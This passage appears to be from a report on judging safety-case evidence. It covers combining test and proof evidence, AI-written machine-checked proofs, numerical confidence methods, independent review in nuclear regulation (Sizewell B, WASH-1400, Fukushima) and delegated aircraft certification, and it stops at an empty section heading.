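In this example, the safe figure never falls below one in 2,000, however many tests the system passes, because the expert has not said how the failure probability might be distributed below that point. This limit disappears if she gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Each test the system passes then makes that possibility a little more likely. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable making this judgement about a very simple system, especially one with a formal proof that it was correct.

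### Two lines of evidence and what they share

A safety case can combine tests and a proof as two separate lines of evidence for one claim. Suppose that either would establish the claim if it were sound, and that the reviewer has a doubt of x₁ about one and x₂ about the other. The claim loses its support only if both are unsound, which has the probability

x₁x₂ + ρ × √[x₁(1 − x₁) × x₂(1 − x₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the doubts. It is zero if they are independent and, when the doubts are equal, one if they always coincide. With 5 per cent doubt in each line, the formula simplifies to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. The joint doubt is then 0.25 per cent if the doubts are independent, about 1.7 per cent if their correlation is 0.3, and 5 per cent if they always coincide, in which case the second line adds nothing. Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the figure for independent doubts.

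A reviewer can hardly measure this correlation from one safety case, but she can ask what single mistake would spoil both lines of evidence. For example, if two teams tested the AI model on the same unrealistic practice networks, both results could be wrong for that reason.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models how tests and a proof combine. The tests depend on the oracle, and the proof depends on the specification, the formal description of what the software should do. If the engineers misunderstood the task, they may well have made the same mistake in the oracle and the specification. In one numerical example, the reviewer has 12 per cent doubt after seeing the tests or the proof alone, and 4.5 per cent after seeing both. The second line of evidence reduces the doubt considerably, but a reviewer who assumed the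 two were independent would multiply the doubts and get 1.4 per cent, less than a third of the doubt that remains.

In another example, a second line of evidence can lower the reviewer's confidence. She begins 80 per cent confident that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. About 10,000 tests without a failure would alone raise her confidence to 99.96 per cent, and a successful proof alone would raise it to 96.6 per cent. With both, her confidence is 96.7 per cent, so learning of the proof after seeing the tests would make her less confident.

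Her earlier beliefs explain this. She thought the software very unlikely to be free of faults, so she gave a proof against a correct specification less than a one per cent chance of succeeding. She also assumed that a proof against a wrong specification would always succeed. When the proof succeeds, she begins to suspect the specification, and then the oracle the tests relied on. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever be in this situation. Still, the reasoning is sound, and a milder form of it is common. If a new AI model got a perfect score on a safety test that every earlier model had failed, a careful reviewer would check the test before accepting the result.

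### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input at once, which testing can do only for very simple systems. But proofs about real software are usually too long and technical for a reviewer to follow. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let a program check the proof instead. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program, the checker, confirms that every step obeys fixed logical rules. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann favours having AI systems write such proofs. He explains in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if they produce nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The reviewer does not need to trust the author, because she relies on the checker, which is small enough for specialists to examine thoroughly.

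Mathematicians have started to accept major results on this basis. In November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that he published the proof as Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and that two organisations reviewed the code and confirmed the result. They still had to check that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement, which is manageable because mathematicians can state the conjecture in a few lines.

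Software seldom has such a short, agreed statement of what it should do. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call on the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing had missed such faults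 for years.

A reviewer who cannot read these proofs can still accept that the stated properties hold, because Rocq has checked the proofs. She must still decide whether those are the properties she needs, since a program that never crashes can still show one customer another customer's records. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A bank that runs the same library on different processors cannot assume that the guarantee carries over.

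The software company Succinct met the same problem when it used Claude to prove the correctness of a cryptographic protocol. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. No checker can confirm that a formal statement says what it was meant to say, so people have to read the statements themselves, which for a full protocol may mean a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. According to the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, a reader of such a proof must also trust the tools that translate real code into the checker's language.

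A proof may also describe something slightly different from the program that people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several outside partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. An evaluator could use it to confirm that a company is offering customers the same model that she tested. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol works. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they do not promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree, and someone has to compare them by hand. The fast verifier for everyday use has agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is reassuring but has the same limits as any evidence from testing.

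Choosing the right property to prove may be as hard as proving it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude looked for 21 known bugs by trying to prove, informally and without a checker, that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. The second result is probably too favorable, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke and so told Claude roughly where to look, which a reviewer of new software could not do.

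None of this proves the claim in the board member's report, because nobody has formally defined "well-protected computer systems" or everything a model might try against them. She might reasonably ask for proofs about simpler software around the model, such as the program that records its actions, and rely on other evidence for what the model itself can do.

### Putting a number on a whole safety case

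If a reviewer can put a number on her confidence in each piece of evidence, she could in principle combine the numbers into one figure for the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that this would be useful for AI because the top claim is often a yes-or-no statement, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk, but the evidence often cannot support an unqualified answer.

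One of that paper's examples is the claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It rests on three sub-claims, including that monitoring detects every novel cyber attack within a day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each sub-claim and that the company needs all three to hold. If the sub-claims are independent, her confidence that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If she doesn't know how they are related, it could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent.

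In this example, each extra sub-claim lowers confidence because it is one more thing that can go wrong, whereas a second, separate line of evidence for the same claim would raise it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, therefore choose the formula according to how the sub-claims are related. They previously multiplied confidences throughout, but no longer recommend this for general use because it gives a low result for almost any large argument, however good. For instance, twenty sub-claims at 99 per cent each give about 82 per cent.

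The choice of formula for combining evidence can matter more than the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. A reviewer is 95 per cent confident in the claim from testing and 90 per cent confident from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Their old method would give a combined confidence of 85.5 per cent. Their new one multiplies the doubts instead, which gives 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by the reviewer's confidence that the two lines of evidence are independent and sufficient. If that is 90 per cent, the final figure is 89.5 per cent. They conclude that a second line of evidence adds little when its independence is in doubt.

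This last step seems to reduce confidence too much. The result is lower than the 95 per cent that testing alone gave, and learning that static analysis overlaps with testing is no reason to trust the tests less. Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for overlapping evidence would keep the figure at 95 per cent or above. A board that saw only the final number could not tell that it depended on this choice.

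In 2017, two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, published counterexamples to earlier methods of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method avoids these counterexamples, but its inputs are still subjective. The 90 per cent confidence in the monitoring, for example, is somebody's opinion rather than a measurement. Combining several such opinions into a figure like 89.5 per cent makes them look more precise than they are.

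Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the inputs are judgements, but reply that words are no safer than numbers. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to calculate confidence only after checking the logic of a case and dealing with the objections to it.

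Used this way, the numbers help more to identify which judgements matter than to decide whether a case is good enough. The board member could ask for the calculation to be run twice, first assuming the doubts are independent and then assuming they are correlated. If she would approve the release either way, she does not need to settle whether they are independent. If she would approve it only when they are, she should find out what the two lines of evidence have in common before she votes.

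## Independent assessment in nuclear power

Two lines of evidence can share a weakness because the same people produced both, or because different people made the same mistake. Nuclear operators and regulators try to guard against this by having a system re-examined by someone who did not design it and gains nothing from its approval. They have detailed rules about who may do this, and there are several well-documented cases in which it went wrong.

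### What makes an assessor independent

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to work without bias. Its guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), explains how an assessor can demonstrate it. The assessor should not manage the activity, have a vested interest in it, or have helped develop the ideas being examined. The assessor should also know enough to challenge the reasoning.

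IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three parts. Assessors have technical independence if they form their own understanding of the problem and use their own methods and tools. They have managerial independence if they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the project managers' permission. They have financial independence if the project managers do not control their budget and so cannot cut it over findings they dislike.

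A separate safety team inside the company that wants approval can be technically independent. It also has a good deal of managerial independence if it reports to the safety director and can reach the board without going through the project's managers, as ONR expects. It has much less financial independence, because its members may lose their jobs if the project fails. ONR accepts such a team as a source of challenge, but it does not count any employee or director as an independent member of the safety committee that every nuclear site must have.

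Under ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on these committees, a member is also not independent if he benefits from the company in any way other than his committee fee. A professor who earns a few thousand pounds for attending meetings can still count as independent, but not if he is also a paid consultant who designs the company's pumps. ONR and its American counterpart recover most of their costs from the companies they regulate, but a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision.

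A rival firm whose engineers trained in the same methods is harder to classify. It shares no manager or budget with the applicant, but it may want a competitor to fail, or go easy on one that will review its own work next year. Its main weakness is that it may repeat the applicant's technical errors and report that the results agree, for example if both firms use the same program to predict how pipes crack. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal this, so an approver has to ask what data, tools and training the two firms share. For software, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to expect checking methods that differ from the supplier's wherever that is reasonably practicable.

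### The British chain of review

The licensee, the company that holds the site licence, owns the safety case and is legally responsible for it, but may hire others to write parts of it. Since June 2026, ONR has asked licensees, in its guide to safety cases, to disclose where they used artificial intelligence, for instance to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis.

People inside the licensee who did not write the safety case then review it. Many companies call this independent nuclear safety assessment. ONR expects the depth of the review to match the danger and nobody to assess their own work. The wider internal oversight team should be able to advise managers to halt an activity, and managers should need its agreement before significant steps such as restarting a plant. If managers receive a letter of concern from the team and decide not to act, ONR expects them to record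 why.

The most important cases go next to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one. The licensee must send ONR each new member's qualifications and experience, and ONR can reject the appointment. The licensee must also send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days.

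The committee only advises. ONR does not want licensees to ask the committee to approve or endorse anything, because that would undermine its advisory role. The committee can still tell the board that a safety case is inadequate and recommend rejecting it. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This requirement gives the committee considerable influence, although it has no veto.

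The duty to notify ONR covers only advice that, if ignored, could significantly affect safety or lead to a breach of the licence. The licensee can drop the committee's other points without telling ONR, so much depends on how people classify each comment and whether anyone follows it up. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 51711* (2023), an inspector rated the committee at a reactor site under construction in Somerset "green" (satisfactory), but advised the company to track the committee's important advice more systematically and to seek the board's views on the quality of that advice.

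ONR's own specialists review the case last. They read selected parts closely, ask for the evidence behind them and sometimes commission their own calculations. They do not repeat the licensee's analysis, which would be impossible for a large plant. Under the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), they choose which parts to read according to the risk, and also consider how new the technology is, how much is uncertain and how well the licensee has performed. When they inspect how a licensee manages its safety cases, ONR tells them to sample what happens in practice as well as the written arrangements.

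Sampling is much better at revealing careless work than at finding a single mistake. Suppose a safety case rests on 400 technical reports and an inspector picks 20 at random. If 40 of the reports contain a serious error, she has almost a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one report does, her chance is 5 per cent. Real inspectors improve on this by choosing the reports where an error seems most likely or would do most harm, but only for kinds of error they can imagine. An approval based on sampling is therefore better evidence of the licensee's general standard of work than of the quality of any report that nobody from ONR opened.

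ONR is changing where its inspectors concentrate. A government taskforce called in 2025 for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. In a July consultation, ONR (2026) proposed "regulatory focus levels", which are levels of risk low enough that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a site meets them. For the yearly radiation dose to a person outside the site, the level would be 0.1 millisieverts, compared with 0.02 for the objective it replaces. ONR said it would publish the final principles by the end of 2026. The change would free specialists to work on larger risks, provided the licensee's dose estimate is right.

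### The intelligent customer

Contractors do much of the work in a nuclear safety case, and a licensee that does not understand that work cannot really own the case. ONR therefore requires each licensee to be an "intelligent customer", which its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines as one that can tell when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge the result before accepting it.

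If a contractor prepares a safety case, the licensee has to check that the contractor is competent, follows a suitable method and uses the right data and assumptions. The licensee must know enough to challenge the work and to understand how the limits of the analysis affect the case. It should also be able to lead in presenting the argument to ONR. But it does not need the expertise to do the detailed analysis itself.

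This standard requires more knowledge than Hardwig's layperson has, who must leave the expert to judge whether an objection is good, but less than a person would need to do the work alone. A licensee's engineer might be unable to write a program that models the flow of cooling water, but she should know that its developers tested it only at certain pressures, and notice when a contractor uses it outside that range. This skill takes years to acquire and is easy to lose. ONR asks licensees to plan for the departure of the only person who understands a contractor's work, and it says poor decisions about contractors contributed directly to the Deepwater Horizon explosion and to problems building reactors in France and Finland.

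ONR calls the licensee's board the "ultimate" intelligent customer and expects its members to have training for the role. A director with a background in finance could meet this expectation without learning reactor physics, because the capability belongs to the organisation as a whole. She would need to know which employees can challenge each contractor, and whether they have done so.

ONR's safety case guide for inspectors also reproduces findings from the inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, criticised owners who routinely bought safety cases from consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and audits that examined the process but not the substance. Staff at the Nimrod's home base did not know that its safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's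 site, gave full access to it.

### The American chain

In the United States, the applicant sends a safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff review it against federal regulations and a published review plan, question the applicant, and run their own calculations on selected points. They therefore sample, as British inspectors do, but against more detailed rules. The staff then publish a safety evaluation, and for major applications the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews both the analysis and the evaluation. The committee has up to 15 part-time members, mostly engineers and scientists, and writes directly to the commissioners who head the agency.

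In 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough information to be sure that a planned fast reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission allowed construction anyway and did not publish the committee's report. In response, Congress made the committee permanent by law in 1957 and required it to report publicly on licence applications. The reactor partly melted down in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked its coolant, a particular fault the committee had not predicted.

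The British committees advise the licensee, while the Advisory Committee advises the regulator. American nuclear operators also have their own safety review committees. A British committee can raise a problem before the licensee asks for approval, and its members know the site well, but outsiders rarely see its advice. The Advisory Committee usually gets involved later and depends more on what the applicant and the NRC's staff choose to present. But its letters are public, so anyone can see when the commissioners don't follow its advice.

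In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. He also ordered an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. Focusing on novel issues is a reasonable way to use a small group of experts, but if the NRC's staff decide which issues are novel, the committee will be less able to find what the staff have overlooked.

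### Software that nobody can fully verify

Reviewers cannot calculate how often a large program will fail the way they can calculate the strength of a pipe, and they can seldom test the program for long enough to find out. Britain therefore requires two kinds of evidence, which ONR calls production excellence and independent confidence-building measures.

For production excellence, the supplier shows that it built the software well from the first specification to the finished system. It follows recognised standards, manages quality, and tests every function. People who did not write the specification or the design must check the finished system against the specification. If the licensee finds a weakness in this work, it has to compensate with measures aimed at that weakness.

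The confidence-building measures are a fresh assessment of the finished product by a team independent of the supplier. The team analyses the software, checks how the supplier designed and built it, and assesses whether the tests were good enough. Its methods may include static analysis and statistical testing. For the most important systems, people independent of this team must also judge whether its measures were rigorous enough. A licensee can't count the same work both as compensation for a weakness in production and as independent confirmation.

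ONR expects this approach for any safety system for which the licensee claims a failure rate much lower than about three in ten demands. It considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system, so a licensee that needs more protection must add another system. If a licensee uses separate systems for the most important safety functions and one of them relies on a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

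Each kind of evidence is also a check on the other. If the independent team finds many faults, ONR treats them as a sign that the supplier's process let others through. The licensee must then correct the faults, re-examine that process for similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

Nobody has a formula for how far strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of the other. ONR allows some trade-off but requires both to be sound. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* describes research the consultancy is leading on how to balance the two. It also notes a shortage of qualified staff in the industry, which makes it harder to find a second team that is both expert and independent of the first.

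### The protection software at Sizewell B

The method took shape in the early 1990s at Sizewell B in Suffolk, the first reactor in Britain to rely on software for its main protection system. The system monitors the reactor and, if conditions become dangerous, shuts it down and starts emergency cooling. Westinghouse supplied the system, which had about 100,000 lines of code. The operator, Nuclear Electric, had to convince the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, that the system was reliable enough.

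Nuclear Electric originally wanted to claim no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Two inspectors, Hunns and Wainwright, explained in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (1991) that they would treat the software as a special case and ask for both excellent production and independent assessment. Westinghouse supplied the evidence on production, including checks by a verification team separate from its designers.

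Nuclear Electric arranged the independent work. NNC, a British engineering company, reviewed the design. TA Consultancy Services analysed the code with MALPAS, a set of tools that works out mathematically what each part of a program does, so that analysts can compare it with the specification. Because Westinghouse had not written its specifications in mathematical form, the analysts first had to translate them. Nuclear Electric's own staff compared the programmers' code with the instructions stored in the system's chips, in case the conversion had introduced errors. Rolls-Royce and Associates tested the system on a rig that simulated reactor faults.

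These checks raised many queries and led to some corrections. The inspectors were satisfied that none of the problems would have prevented a necessary shutdown. Testing alone could hardly have established the original claim, because that would have taken about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. Software reliability researchers later described a final claim of about one failure in 1,000 demands, which would need a tenth as many tests. For the more frequent kinds of fault, the reactor also had a second protection system that used magnetic components and no software. Sizewell B began supplying electricity in February 1995.

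The inspectors therefore accepted a weaker claim, a large body of indirect evidence and a second system that did not share the software's faults. The second system probably mattered most, because it would limit the harm if the inspectors were wrong about the code. The outside firms that did the independent checks were independent of Westinghouse, but Nuclear Electric paid them and wanted its reactor approved. They also started from broadly the same account of what the system should do, so a mistake in that account could have gone unnoticed in every check.

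The reactor's later record can provide little evidence for the judgement. If the system had faced 30 real demands since 1995 and met them all, that would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one in ten demands.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The best-known American case of weak review concerns a calculation of the risk from reactor accidents. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to direct the study. His team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated the probability of each. The final report, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975 and put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

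Critics in Congress and elsewhere questioned the figures, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Its members included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute. In September 1978 the group reported that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". The group could not say whether the estimates of accident probabilities were too high or too low. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a common cause. It also said that the study's summary described the full study poorly.

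The Lewis group also examined why earlier reviewers had not corrected this. The group found the report "inscrutable" because readers could seldom follow a calculation from start to finish. Outsiders had commented on a draft in 1974, but the study team did not properly address some of their strongest objections. An opportunity to comment is therefore weak evidence of independent review unless reviewers can trace the reasoning and the authors must answer their objections.

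The group still thought the study had made the analysis of reactor safety more rational, and it recommended wider use of its techniques. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. WASH-1400 had identified both as important sources of risk, so readers who ignored the whole study because of its poor error bounds would have missed a useful warning.

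Congress had already separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion when it created the NRC, which began work in 1975. The NRC's next major risk study covered five reactors and stated its uncertainties much more fully, using formal methods to collect experts' judgements. Outside panels criticised the 1987 draft, and the NRC revised it substantially before publishing the final version in 1990. The agency now expects outside peer review of many of the risk models that operators use to support their applications.

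### Fukushima and the regulator's ties to industry

Japan had two layers of government review before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated reactors, and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work. But the agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the ministry. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, which lost almost all electrical power, and three reactors melted down.

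The Japanese parliament appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, to investigate the accident. Its July 2012 report called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to act.

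The second layer of review had failed in the same way. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether operators should prepare for a long loss of all power. It decided they did not need to, and asked the operators to draft the reasons. Officially, two public bodies had examined the matter, but both relied on the reasoning of companies that wanted to avoid the expense.

Kurokawa's commission also found that the regulators knew less than the companies they supervised, and so relied on them for information and advice. Even an honest official who cannot question a company's analysis may repeat it. ONR requires licensees to be able to challenge work, and regulators therefore need the same ability, which new reporting lines alone will not give them.

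Japan abolished both bodies in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission outside the economy ministry. The law in principle barred its officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the authority introduced stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures, which existing reactors had to meet before restarting. In 2014 it absorbed a separate organisation of technical specialists, which gave it more in-house expertise.

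A regulator can also resist challenge for reasons unrelated to industry. ONR's *Culture assessment report 2023* (2023) found that the regulator's drive to protect its reputation can make it risk-averse and closed to challenge and learning. An inspector in such an organisation may find it hard to reopen an approval that her colleagues have defended in public.

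## Delegated approval in aviation

Nuclear inspectors read only part of a safety case, but they choose that part and judge it themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on the companies it regulates. When Boeing designs an airliner, the FAA authorises some of Boeing's own engineers to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of the design meet the rules. Most aviation authorities practise some form of this delegation.

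### How an airliner gets its type certificate

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, which lists the rules the design must meet and the version of each that applies. They then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that it has met each rule. For example, it might calculate the strength of a wing, bend one until it breaks, or fly the aircraft close to a stall. When they need to negotiate an unusual point, they set out their positions in an issue paper, and the FAA must close every issue paper before it certifies the aircraft. For each rule, someone with authority from the FAA examines the evidence and makes a finding of compliance. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate.

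Under one rule, the worse the effect of an equipment failure, the less likely the failure must be. A catastrophic failure, which would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance puts this at one in a billion or less per flight hour, and explains it as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

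The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. They chose 100 for convenience, and nobody had counted the possible failures of a particular aircraft.

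No test programme could run long enough to confirm such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided that no single event disables both. The sociologist John Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that relying on this kind of redundancy leads regulators to make imperfect predictions. In June 1982, for example, a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines over Indonesia when it flew through volcanic ash. The crew restarted enough of them to land safely.

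Such arithmetic does not work for software, because software does not wear out as a pump does and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Regulators instead accept a standard called DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The standard assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst failure the software could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of these someone else must check.

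| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives with independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | may exceed 1 in 100,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks for many more of them. The objectives include tracing the code to its requirements and testing it thoroughly. For example, if a program may lower the aircraft's nose only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, level A tests must show that changing either condition alone changes what the program does.

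None of the objectives is a failure rate. DO-178C warns that engineers cannot infer how often a program will fail from its level, so they cannot include a failure rate for it in their calculations as they would for a pump. Two programs could meet all 71 objectives and fail at very different rates. John Rushby, who later helped develop Assurance 2.0, wrote in 1993 that since engineers cannot measure "how well we've done", they look at "how hard we tried".

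Much also depends on work that other engineers do before the programmers start. If they underestimate how bad a failure would be, the software will get a lower level and fewer checks. If they specify the wrong behaviour, the programmers can meet every objective and still deliver software that does the wrong thing.

### Designees and company-wide delegation

The FAA and its predecessors have used designees, private individuals with authority to act for the regulator, since Congress first allowed this in the 1920s. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes the designees who assess aircraft designs as manufacturers' employees, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience. The manufacturer pays and usually nominates them, while the FAA selects, trains and supervises them.

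Designees' share of the work grew quickly. The FAA had about three designees for each member of its certification staff in 1980 and eleven by 1992. Congressional auditors concluded in 1993 that designees were carrying out 90 to 95 per cent of regulatory activities.

A regulator's staff are least equipped to examine new technology, which needs the closest examination. In principle, the FAA delegates routine findings and keeps the critical ones. But a 1989 internal review found that its staff had delegated practically all the certification work on the 747-400's advanced flight management system, because they did not know the system well enough to help set the tests or verify the results. Branches dealing with advanced computers delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while those dealing with more familiar technology, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least.

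In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule creating Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company to run a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. Until Congress changed the law in 2020, Boeing could appoint the unit's members under procedures the FAA had approved. During that period, the FAA mainly judged Boeing's system for choosing these employees and protecting them from pressure, rather than judging each designee as it had before.

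About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit in 2019, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which an international team produced at the FAA's invitation. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, gives a more recent but rougher comparison of about 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 or more engineers at Boeing.

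The FAA keeps the power to set rules, grant exemptions and issue the type certificate. For each project, it also decides which certification plans and findings to retain rather than delegate. The international team could not tell how anyone chose which matters to send to the FAA's engineers. Other authorities publish guidelines for this choice, which typically call for attention to features that are critical, new, or similar to ones that have caused trouble.

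### Downer's argument that regulators judge people

Downer has the most developed account of why regulators delegate so much. Tests cannot directly confirm the reliability that the rules demand, so regulators must rely on calculations and smaller tests, and someone has to judge how well these represent real flight. Downer published a version of *Watching the Watchmaker* in 2010 as *Trust and technology*, and extended the argument in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024).

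One of his examples is a test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. They cannot afford to destroy many engines, so they try to recreate the worst possible strike, which means deciding where the engine is most vulnerable and how fast the bird should travel. The FAA chose 200 knots and argued that a higher speed would put less stress on the fan blades. The airline pilots' union doubted this and pointed out that airliners often fly faster than that at low altitude. Settling this dispute over a single setting in one engine test takes materials science, statistics and ornithology.

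Downer argues that no rule book can resolve all these questions, so answering them takes good judgement. That judgement depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by working closely on a design. FAA staff would lack this knowledge even with an unlimited budget, because they do not build aircraft. They therefore have to leave many technical judgements to the manufacturer's engineers and decide which engineers to trust. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. One engineer told him that knowing whom to trust is "a totally social question". FAA staff know enough to follow a conversation between designers, and they hear from the designees who is careful and which projects worry people.

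The FAA is in a stronger position than Hardwig's layperson because it can select its experts, train them and withdraw their authority. But these powers do not explain how airliners can be so safe if nobody can verify an aircraft's reliability in advance. The international team put the recent world average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that people can know how reliable jetliners are, but not how reliable nuclear reactors are, because manufacturers change jetliner designs slowly and airlines fly them for an enormous number of hours. A new airliner shares most of its design with earlier ones. When one crashes, investigators look for the cause and engineers correct it across the fleet. Because the industry is reluctant to depart from proven designs, which Downer calls "innovative restraint", engineers have to predict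 only the effects of a fairly small change to something with a long public record. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and society cannot accept learning from many accidents, so a similar calculation for a reactor deserves less trust.

Even airline service cannot confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight hour for a particular failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 15 million hours annually. A year without the failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it happens less than once in five million hours. Confirming the one-in-a-billion rate would take 200 such years. Service experience is much better evidence about the accident rate of whole aircraft.

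### Objections to relying on the manufacturer's engineers

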